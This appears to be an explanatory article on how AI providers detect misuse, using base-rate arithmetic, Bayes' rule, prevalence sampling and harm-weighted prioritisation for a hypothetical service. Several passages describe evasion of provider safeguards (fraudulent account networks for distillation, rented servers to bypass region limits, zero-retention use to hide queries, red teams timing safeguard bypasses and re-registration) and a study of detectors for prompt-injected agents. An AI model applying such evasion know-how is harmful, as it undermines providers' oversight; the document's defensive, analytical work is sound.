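# Base rates and enforcement priorities in detecting misuse of AI services

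## How providers detect misuse, and why rare danger is hard to find

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid certain uses and watch for people who break the rules. These violations vary greatly in seriousness. Some people try to plan an attack, develop a weapon or break into a company's network. Many more make harmless requests that the rules forbid, or use the service from a country where the company does not offer it. A provider that finds a violation can warn the user, restrict or close the account and, in a few cases, tell the police.

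Nearly all users follow the rules, most of those who don't do little damage, and very few are dangerous. The dangerous users are hard to find because they are so rare. When a problem is rare enough, a test for it can be right about almost everyone and still produce mostly false alarms, as doctors know from screening healthy people for uncommon diseases. The share of all accounts that belong to a given class is called the base rate, or prevalence, of that class.

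A hypothetical service has 10,000,000 active accounts a month. One hundred are dangerous accounts, which someone is using in a serious attempt to cause grave harm, such as mass-casualty violence, weapons development or a major cyberattack. Another 200,000 commit low-harm violations, which break the rules but do little damage. The other 9,799,900 comply. The service's staff can review 1,000 accounts a month.

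### What a provider can observe

A provider sees more than the text of conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states in its *US privacy policy* that it collects users' prompts and uploaded files, along with their names, contact details, payment information and transaction history. It also records IP addresses, device identifiers, access times and rough location, and receives information from security partners. OpenAI tells users in the same policy that it monitors content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

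This view has gaps. Separate agreements govern the content that OpenAI handles for business customers, including those who connect their own software to its models. Some business services also offer zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of requests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a platform for virologists that used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking.

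A provider can judge what it sees at the level of a single message, a whole conversation, an account, or an operator, meaning the person or group behind one or more accounts. Evidence that is plain at one level can be invisible at another. Checks on single messages mostly lead to mild responses. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model's reply, and bans an account only for egregious behavior. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message may look harmless until someone reads it alongside others. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get goods with military uses past European trade controls. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lookups each seemed mundane, which Anthropic says makes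 this kind of activity particularly hard to identify.

Sometimes even an account's full history is not enough to reveal misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for their own models. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request many honest customers also make. The campaigns were detectable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt. Anthropic traced the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses and technical data attached to the requests, and in one campaign the accounts also shared payment methods.

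The number of accounts can be higher or lower than the number of operators behind them. Anthropic's investigators linked nine accounts to a freelance team that was building software for autonomous attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary work. In another investigation, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The figures for the invented service count accounts because those are what a provider can close, but 100 dangerous accounts may not correspond to 100 dangerous people.

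### From a flag to a ban or a referral

In April 2026 OpenAI described how it handles possible violence on ChatGPT. A user might spend three weeks writing about a grudge against a former employer and then ask how many guards work at the entrance to the building.

Automated systems do the first check. A classifier, which is a model trained to recognize one kind of content, might score the question about the guards as possible planning of an attack. OpenAI also uses reasoning models (which work through a case before giving an answer), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that other users can also start the process by reporting what they have seen. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) similarly describes several classifiers running on a conversation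 at once, each detecting a specific type of harm. Cost limits how thorough this first check can be. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practice on online platforms, notes that running a large reasoning model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to save such models for the ambiguous cases that smaller ones handle badly.

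If a system reacts to the question, it raises a flag, an automated mark saying that a message, conversation or account may break a rule. At this point, nobody has decided anything about the user. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time. The three weeks of grievance become relevant at this stage, because the same question could have come from a novelist or from a firm bidding for the security contract. OpenAI says it uses human review because an automated system may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can find a violation, pass the case on for closer examination, give it low priority, or dismiss it.

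OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a limited subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm. Staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, then may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If the danger to others seems imminent and credible, OpenAI also refers the case to the police or another authority. Few cases get that far. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the number.

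Some investigations start without an automated flag. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources among its investigators' sources of leads. The inquiry behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated posts on social media and ended with a ban on a cluster of accounts. For most misuse, though, automated detection largely determines what human reviewers see, and even careful reviewers cannot correct a miss that never reaches them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*, for example, states that internal expert review happens only when a classifier flags potential abuse.

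### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Suppose the invented service runs a detector over all its accounts for a month, with these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 19,800 | 9,980,100 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 19,890 | 9,980,110 | 10,000,000 |

Recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of dangerous accounts that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-dangerous accounts that it flags, here 19,800 out of 9,999,900, or about 0.2%. Precision (called positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of flagged accounts that are dangerous, here 90 out of 19,890, or about 0.45%, which is one flag in 221.

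The detector is excellent by the first two measures, but almost none of the accounts it flags are dangerous. At 1,000 accounts a month, staff would need about 20 months to review one month's flags. Its accuracy, the share of all accounts it classifies correctly, is 99.8%, but this figure doesn't help in judging the detector, because one that never flagged anybody would score 99.999%.

It is easy to mistake "the detector flags 90% of dangerous accounts" for "90% of flagged accounts are dangerous". The first percentage is out of the 100 dangerous accounts, while the second is out of the 19,890 flagged accounts. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, for half a century. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors that try to predict unethical actions, cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky from 1973. It uses the term for detectors that perform well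 on paper but raise many false alarms because the malicious event is rare.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in. Here it converts the probability of a flag given danger, which a test of the detector can measure, into the probability of danger given a flag, which is what a reviewer needs to know. Write *D* for "the account is dangerous" and *F* for "the detector flags it". There are two ways to work out the probability that both are true. One can start with the dangerous accounts and ask what share of them the detector flags, or start with the flagged accounts and ask what share of them are dangerous. The answers must agree:

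$$P(F \mid D)\,P(D) = P(D \mid F)\,P(F)$$

Dividing both sides by *P(F)* isolates precision, *P(D | F)*. A flag can fall either on a dangerous account or on one that is not, so *P(F)* is the sum of those two possibilities. With π for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the result is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Precision is the rate of correct flags divided by the rate of all flags. For the invented service, π is 0.00001, so correct flags amount to 0.9 × 0.00001, or 0.000009 of all accounts. False flags amount to about 0.00198 of all accounts, 220 times as many. Even if the detector caught all 100 dangerous accounts, precision would rise only from 0.45% to 0.50%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 0.90%.

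OpenAI made a gain of the second kind with a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimates, from an evaluation on user-uploaded images, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1/0.52), which fits OpenAI's description of "about twice".

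The rule can also be written in terms of odds, which shows how strong a flag would have to be to make danger likely. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a dangerous account is than any other account to produce a piece of evidence. For a flag it is *r* divided by *f*, about 455 in the example. Multiplying the odds of danger before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 220, so danger remains very unlikely even after the flag.

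Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turned this relation around to find the weakest flag that would reach a chosen precision. If the target is α, then:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. Pollanen studied the scoring tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offense before trial. At a base rate of 3%, such a tool would need a ratio of about 32, but published evidence puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. Pollanen also proved that rescaling the scores cannot close this gap, because it doesn't change how the tool ranks defendants. The invented detector is far stronger than those tools, but with one dangerous account in 100,000, it would need a ratio of 99,999 to be right half the time. At 90% recall, it could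 wrongly flag only 90 of almost ten million harmless accounts.

### The third class

So far the calculation has divided accounts into two classes, dangerous ones and all the rest, which is how textbooks usually present base rates. For AI services, this hides an important difference within the second class, because the 0.2% false-positive rate is an average over two groups that the detector flags at very different rates.

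| Class | Accounts | Share of accounts | Share of class flagged | Flags | Share of flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 100 | 0.001% | 90% | 90 | 0.45% |
| Low-harm violation | 200,000 | 2% | 5% | 10,000 | 50.28% |
| Compliant | 9,799,900 | 98% | 0.1% | 9,800 | 49.27% |

Low-harm violators are 2% of accounts but receive half of the flags. The detector is 50 times as likely to flag them as compliant users. A real detector might behave like this because minor and serious violations can leave similar traces. Several of the weapons and biology cases that Anthropic published involved people who got around its regional restrictions with rented servers or private networks. A student whose only violation is using the service from a restricted country would do the same. Some compliant accounts also look suspicious, such as those of security researchers and thriller writers. Specialists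 use the term "hard negatives" for cases that resemble dangerous ones but are not dangerous.

With three classes, the denominator of Bayes' rule gets a third term. If π with a subscript is the share of accounts in each class and *q* is the rate at which the detector flags that class, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q_D\,\pi_D}{q_D\,\pi_D + q_L\,\pi_L + q_C\,\pi_C}$$

where *D* stands for dangerous, *L* for low-harm and *C* for compliant. The two-class formula gives the same answer provided that *f* comes from the right mixture of the other two classes. The trouble is that testers can easily get the mixture wrong. If they measured false positives only on compliant accounts, they would find a rate of 0.1%, expect about 10,000 false flags and predict a precision of 0.89%, twice the true figure. The mixture can also shift after the test. Were the number of low-harm violators to double, precision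 would drop to 0.30%, although the detector and the number of dangerous accounts had stayed exactly as they were.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) provides experimental evidence of such an effect in detectors that look for AI agents acting on instructions an attacker has planted. When 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector had a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the share of hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks) among the harmless sessions moved that figure between 3.9% and 11.7%. Agent sessions are not user accounts, and the size of the effect may well differ on a chat service, but the arithmetic is the same. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that when experts checked items a language model had wrongly labeled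 as violations, they typically found borderline material and rarely found benign content.

The third class can also lead a team to misread a detector's record. Of the 19,890 flags, 10,090 fall on accounts that have broken some rule. A team that counts a flag as correct whenever the reviewer finds a violation will report a precision of 51%, although the precision for danger is still 0.45%. Firms count success in different ways, so their figures are not interchangeable. Among the early users of OpenAI's image classifier, according to Newsroom America, fal reported that reviewers had confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI reported that one flagged case in four had led to a ban.

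Even if the detector stopped flagging compliant accounts, more than 99 in 100 of its remaining flags would still be false alarms about danger, because only 90 of the 10,090 would point to real danger.

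## Estimating how common each kind of misuse is

Unlike the provider of the invented service, a real provider has to estimate its base rates. The easiest number to start from is how many accounts it has banned, but that number depends on the provider's rules and detectors as much as on its users.

### What ban counts measure

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months on a web page called the Transparency Hub. The figures below come from the editions dated February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column counts what the company reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation.

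| Period | Banned accounts | Child-safety reporting |
|---|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 15,079 reports |

The nearly eightfold rise in bans between the last two periods doesn't show that the number of dangerous Claude users rose by as much. Anthropic can ban users for violating its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms of service, or its policy on supported regions. It doesn't break down the total by reason, so a student in an unsupported country and a person building malware each count as one ban. It also doesn't give the number of active accounts, which is needed to turn the count into a rate.

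The two editions from 2025 mention only the usage policy. When Anthropic widened the wording in January 2026, it may have begun counting more kinds of ban or just described the same count more fully. But the wording stayed the same when the total jumped to 11.4 million, so a new definition probably doesn't explain the jump.

Large operators can inflate the count too. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's allegation to US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Counting accounts treats that one operator as 25,000 violators. Even so, it would take about 400 campaigns of that size to produce the extra ten million bans. People who return after a ban also add to the total, because each further ban counts again. *Anthropic Says Misuse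 Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers the company's securities filing, reports Anthropic's warning that some users could return through replacement accounts.

Some bans follow several small breaches. OpenAI's report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to publish moderation figures, describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can close the account after repeated misuse. Other bans are mistakes, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 on appeal in the first half of 2026.

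Better detection can increase the number of bans even if users' behavior doesn't change. Suppose a service catches and bans 5% of its 200,000 low-harm violators each month, which is 10,000 accounts. If a new classifier catches 50%, monthly bans rise to 100,000.

It is hard to isolate this effect in real data, as Anthropic's child-safety figures illustrate. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the content it reported rose from 613 pieces to 5,005. Over the same period, its description of its methods changed from hash matching alone to hash matching and classifiers. The classifiers look like the obvious cause, but the breakdown for the first half of 2026 suggests otherwise:

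| Detection method | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hash matching (known images) | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier (new images) | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other, such as grooming or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
| Not accounted for in the breakdown | 254 | 2% |

Hash matching alone led to about 20 times as many reports as the number of pieces of content it had flagged a year earlier. More users, more uploads, wider scanning or a larger database of known images could explain this increase, though a classifier for new images can't. The published figures don't separate the possible causes. The switch from counting pieces of content to counting reports may matter less, since OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists almost equal numbers of each for the first half of 2026 (126,226 pieces and 126,597 reports).

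OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but the companies differ in how many users they have, what those users upload and how the companies search for abuse images. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a ChatGPT user is eight times as likely to upload such images. OpenAI's page doesn't give a total for banned accounts to compare with Anthropic's.

The EU reports come closer to a breakdown by reason, since the law requires providers to sort their actions by type of violation. But according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings to users as suspensions of service, so reading the suspensions as bans would overstate the number of bans. The company also counts two actions when it both restricts the visibility of an item and closes the account behind it. Anthropic's EU report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that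 fall under the law, and only from May to December 2025, so its categories can't be used to divide up the worldwide total.

### Choosing a denominator

A rate of misuse is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic, in its securities filing, estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Free accounts don't affect this figure, and a company that spends $1 million affects it as much as 10,000 people who spend $100 each, so the share of accounts that broke the rules could be much higher or much lower. The estimate also depends on how much misuse Anthropic detects. The company expanded its detection systems in August and September, and said the figure may change as it uncovers activity it had missed.

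Rates per user and per message can differ widely for the same behavior. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only about 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same arithmetic applies to misuse, although these are signs of distress. A single qualifying message is enough to count a user, but that user's ordinary messages lower the per-message rate. Suppose that accounts on the invented service send an average of 50 messages a month, and that each low-harm violator breaks a rule in two of them. The 2% of accounts that are violators then produce violations in only 0.08% of all messages.

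The share of accounts with at least one violation tends to grow as the measurement period gets longer. An account that breaks a rule once in March counts in the monthly figure for March, but in only one of that month's weekly figures.

The right denominator depends on the decision. A team deciding whether to block individual replies needs the rate per message, while a team deciding whether to close accounts needs the rate per account, over the same period that its detector covers. In the example, using the rate per message in a calculation about accounts would understate low-harm violations by a factor of 25.

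### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

To avoid depending on what detectors catch, a provider usually examines a random sample of accounts. It draws the sample from a list of every account active during the month and asks trained reviewers to judge each one without telling them whether a detector flagged it. The share they judge to be violators is an estimate of prevalence.

The list of accounts to sample from has to include those the provider banned partway through the month, or the estimate will miss many of the users it is meant to count. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts and a classifier that sorts messages into 53 categories. A provider could measure misuse with similar methods, but it would need a different sample, because this one excludes banned users and anyone under 18. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study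 of product adoption, but they would bias an estimated rate of misuse downward.

If reviewers examine *n* accounts and find that a share *p* are violators, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A random sample of 10,000 accounts from the invented service would contain about 200 low-harm violators. The estimate would be 2%, with an interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, or 173,000 to 227,000 accounts in the whole service. This is good enough for most purposes, but the staff can review only 1,000 accounts a month, so the sample would take them ten months. In one month they would find about 20 violators, and the interval would be 1.1% to 2.9%.

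The size of the service barely affects how informative a sample is. If the prevalence is the same, a sample of 10,000 is about as informative for a service with a hundred million accounts as for one with ten million.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A provider can examine far more accounts if an automated detector labels them. But the share of accounts it flags is not the prevalence, because it misses some violators and flags some innocent users. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for these errors in 1978, for use with medical screening tests.

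For a violation with prevalence π and a detector with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of accounts flagged, *p*, is:

$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

Subtracting *f* in the numerator removes the flags that would appear even if there were no violators. Dividing by *r* − *f* scales up the remainder to account for violators the detector missed.

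Suppose the service builds a classifier for low-harm violations that takes little compute to run. In tests on accounts that experts have already judged, it flags 80% of violators and 3% of other accounts. The team runs it on a large random sample, and it flags 4.54%. The formula gives (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 200,000 violators, which is the true figure. Using the flagged rate without this correction would give 454,000.

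The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the team had measured *f* as 3.5% instead of 3%, the same 4.54% would yield a prevalence of 1.36%, about a third too low. At 5%, the estimate would be negative. A false-positive rate measured on last year's users, or on a test set with too few borderline accounts, can easily be off by that much. Teams therefore need to measure *r* and *f* on accounts like those in the sample, and the final interval should reflect the uncertainty in both.

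The correction breaks down for rare classes. The detector for dangerous accounts flagged 19,890 of the 10,000,000 accounts, or 0.1989%, and its exact false-positive rate was 0.198002%. The formula then correctly returns 100 dangerous accounts. If the team rounds the false-positive rate to 0.2%, the formula returns about minus 122. If the team's tests had put the rate at 0.19%, it would return about 990. The 90 correct flags are the difference between 19,890 total flags and 19,800 false ones, so a small error in either number can exceed that difference. To bring the estimate within 50 accounts of the truth, the team would have to measure the false-positive rate on roughly 380 million accounts known to be harmless, 38 times as many as the service has.

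### The limit of sampling

Reviewing a random sample of accounts by hand doesn't solve the problem either. If 100 of a service's 10 million accounts are dangerous, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average, and about nine times in ten it would contain none. A sample of this size can't produce an estimate close to 100, because finding no dangerous accounts gives an estimate of zero and finding one gives an estimate of 1,000, ten times too many.

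An empty sample does set an upper limit. If the true prevalence is π, the probability that *n* randomly chosen accounts include no dangerous ones is (1 − π)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-\pi)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 accounts, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 accounts across the service. The service really had 100 dangerous accounts, but after ten months of reading, the staff could only say with 95% confidence that it had no more than 3,000.

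That bound assumes that reviewers recognize every dangerous account they see. If they would recognize only half, the bound doubles to 6,000. False positives distort the estimate even more. Reviewers who wrongly judged one harmless account in 1,000 to be dangerous would flag about ten harmless accounts in the sample, which would imply 10,000 dangerous accounts in the service.

A larger sample would help, but it would have to be impractically large. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous account, the staff would have to review about 300,000 accounts, which would take 25 years. Estimating the rate to within about 50% either way would require around 15 dangerous accounts, and so a sample of about 1.5 million.

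Staff learn more by reviewing the accounts most likely to be dangerous, such as those the detector has flagged. Suppose they spend one month reviewing 1,000 of the detector's 19,890 flags, chosen at random, and find five dangerous accounts. That suggests about 100 among all the flags, with a 95% interval from roughly 30 to 230. A random sample of 1,000 accounts from the whole service would almost certainly contain none. But the estimate covers only flagged accounts. To estimate the total, the team also has to know how many dangerous accounts the detector misses, and measuring recall is hard because examples are also scarce there.

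### Other evidence about rare dangers

Since sampling can't settle how many dangerous accounts there are, a provider has to piece together an estimate from less direct evidence.

Known incidents give a minimum estimate of how common misuse is. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others in that period but chose these because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The sample therefore probably leaves out the most careful attackers, who are less likely to be caught or to leave enough evidence. The number of accounts that count as dangerous also depends heavily on the definition. In this sample, 560 accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, but only 54 used it to move deeper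 into a network they had already broken into.

The same selection makes trends hard to interpret. The share of these accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic believes, but the share would also rise if investigators had become better at documenting serious cases.

If a provider has two sources of known cases, it can use their overlap to estimate how many it has missed, as ecologists do when they count wild animals. Suppose investigators confirm 40 dangerous accounts from automated flags and 10 from outside tips, with four accounts on both lists. The flags caught four of the ten accounts that came from tips, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all dangerous accounts, the total is 40 / 0.4, or 100. This works only if the two sources are independent. A clumsy attacker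 is more likely both to trigger a flag and to attract a tip, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Another way to estimate misuse is to start with outside crime data on how many people commit such offenses. If the police recorded five comparable crimes a year for every 100,000 adults, and each of the service's 10,000,000 accounts belonged to a different, typical adult, the account owners would commit 500 such crimes a year. If each crime took six months to prepare, about 250 people would be preparing one at any given time, and if one in five used the service to do it, there would be 50 dangerous accounts. Every step adds bias. Police figures leave out most plots that came to nothing. The service's users may be younger than the population or live in other countries, and one offender may hold several accounts. Nobody has good data on the share of offenders who use AI,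 and that share has probably changed since last year. The method is even weaker for cyberattacks, because victims often don't report them and the attackers may be anywhere.

Experts can weigh evidence that doesn't fit into a calculation, like what criminals discuss on forums or how much skill an attack requires. Their estimates are more useful as ranges than as single numbers, though the ranges tend to be too narrow. Experts who rely on the same published incidents are also not independent sources, because memorable cases can pull their answers in the same direction. Asking each expert separately, before any discussion, at least stops them from copying one another.

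For the invented service, such evidence might support a range from 10 to 1,000 dangerous accounts. Finding none in a random sample of 10,000 accounts would narrow that range only slightly, because the chance of that result would be 37% if there were 1,000 dangerous accounts and 90% if there were 100. That result would, however, make a figure like 10,000 very hard to believe, since its chance would then be less than 1 in 20,000.

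A provider can still use an estimate with a hundredfold range by putting both ends through Bayes' rule and checking whether the answer changes. With the detector's recall and false-positive rate held fixed, precision would be about 0.05% if there were 10 dangerous accounts and 4.3% if there were 1,000. Anywhere in that range, more than 95% of flags would be false alarms about danger, so the provider should not ban people based on a flag alone. The number of dangerous accounts staff would find by reviewing 1,000 random flags in a month is much less certain, since it could be 43 or could easily be zero.

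## Ranking violations by the harm they can do

To decide which accounts to deal with first, a provider needs to estimate how much harm each account could do and how much of that harm the provider could prevent, as well as how many accounts are dangerous.

### Expected harm averted

A provider can combine these considerations by multiplying four quantities:

$$\text{expected harm averted} = p \times S \times u \times e$$

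Here *p* is the probability that the account is dangerous, given everything the provider knows about it, and *S* is the severity of the harm if the attempt succeeds. The term *u* is how much the AI raises the person's chance of success, and *e* is the chance that acting on the account removes this advantage.

A very low value for any one input can outweigh a high value for another. If a would-be attacker learns only what a search engine would have shown them, *u* is close to zero, and closing the account averts little harm, however terrible the plan. OpenAI applies a similar test in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One of its five criteria for deciding which AI capabilities to track is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same person could not have caused it at the same scale and cost without advanced AI. Closing the account also averts little harm if the person can easily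 open another or move to a rival service, because *e* is then low.

On the invented service, a reviewer judges one account 10% likely to belong to someone planning an attack. The attack would do $100 million of harm, with deaths and injuries given a dollar value so that they can be compared with other losses. The AI raises the attack's chance of success from 3% to 5%, and closing the account has a 25% chance of removing that advantage. The expected harm averted is 0.10 × $100 million × 0.02 × 0.25, or $50,000.

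Suppose 2,000 other accounts have definitely committed low-harm violations. Each does $20 of harm on average, the AI is responsible for half of that harm, and closing the account prevents half of the AI's share. Closing them all would therefore prevent $5 of harm per account, or $10,000 in total. The single account should get attention first, even though it is probably harmless. Whether to close it also depends on how much harm a mistaken closure would do.

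### When the ranking flips

None of these inputs is known precisely. The table shows how much each would have to change, if the others stayed the same, for the single account and the 2,000 minor violators to matter equally.

| Input | Value used | Break-even value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability that the account is dangerous | 10% | 2% |
| Harm from a successful attack | $100 million | $20 million |
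| Increase in the chance of success | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Chance that closing the account helps | 25% | 5% |
| Harm from each minor violation | $20 | $100 |

A provider could easily be wrong by a factor of five about any of these inputs. Smaller errors also compound. If the team had overestimated each of the first four by 50%, the true value of acting on the single account would be about $9,900, and the minor violations would come first.

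The provider can improve its estimate of the probability of danger more than any other input. An unreviewed flagged account on the invented service has only a 0.45% chance of being dangerous, so acting on it would avert $2,250 of expected harm, less than acting on the 2,000 minor violators. If a review confirmed that the account was dangerous, the figure would rise to $500,000, as much as for 100,000 minor violators.

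The ranking of the two classes by total harm is less sensitive to errors in the inputs. If the provider could act on every account, it would avert $50 million of harm from the 100 dangerous accounts and $1 million from the 200,000 minor violators. If there were only 10 dangerous accounts, the low end of the range estimated earlier, acting on them would still avert $5 million. Acting on the minor violators would then avert more harm only if another input were also more than five times too high.

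The formula assumes that the provider removes only the AI's contribution. If a report to the police would stop the whole attack, *u* should be the full 5% chance of success, because the report would also prevent the harm that the person could have done without AI.

### Grading severity

Providers' rules give little indication of how much worse one violation is than another. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits designing biological weapons, submitting AI-assisted work without permission, erotic chats and access from unsupported regions, without ranking them, and the same range of penalties applies to all of them. Anthropic does single out child sexual exploitation, which it promises to report to the authorities.

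Companies address the gravest harms in separate documents, known as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the usage policy and to research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

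These thresholds are too high for ranking individual accounts. An attack that killed ten people would fall below both, though any provider would want to find the account behind it. The frameworks' risk levels also describe what a model can do rather than what a user is doing. For instance, OpenAI's middle tier for biology is for models that can give people with basic training meaningful help creating a known biological or chemical threat. That helps a provider estimate *u* but not judge whether a particular user is dangerous.

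Research on social media offers a more detailed approach. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people, including 40 experts in fields such as content moderation, law and mental health, and had them sort 20 categories of content by severity. From the participants' reasoning, the researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect how severe a harm seems, including the offender's intent, the number of people affected, the vulnerability of the target and how urgently a response is needed.

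Participants did not consider a harm more severe because it was common or illegal. They rated child exploitation and terrorist coordination as more severe than spam, even though spam is far more common. Scheuerman and colleagues also stress that harm varies within a category. On an AI service, "writing malware" could describe both a student copying a textbook example and a gang preparing to lock a hospital's computers, so a single severity score for the category would be wrong for at least one of them.

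The framework doesn't put numbers on these differences. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) tried to do so by surveying 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries. Participants imagined seeing various harmful posts and, for each, named a fine for the poster and an amount Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately. They could enter any sum, because a five-point scale would have hidden how steeply severity rises.

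In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, though countries disagreed about which content was worst. The study measured opinions about posts, not the damage they did, but its result is a reason not to treat ranks as quantities. A provider that scored violations from 1 to 5 and put the scores into the formula would treat the gravest harm as five times as bad as the mildest, when in the invented example it is five million times as bad.

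### How bans affect the remaining risk

The hardest input to estimate may be *e*, the chance that acting on an account helps, because a banned person can come back. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to model this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that take more than two weeks.

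The annual risk is:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty s(t)\,g(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance of success after spending time *t* on an attempt is *s(t)*, and *g(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral gives the average chance of success across attackers. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for one where the assistant is available with its safeguards. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

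Safeguards reduce this risk by making an attempt take longer. If an attacker makes *Q* harmful requests a day and spends a total of *E(r)* days evading safeguards to get *r* of them answered, then:

$$s_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=s_{\text{without safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but *E(r)* days later. To measure the delay, the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Banning the team would interrupt its work, so the developer instead tells the team when it would have lost an account and adds time to its score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't use.

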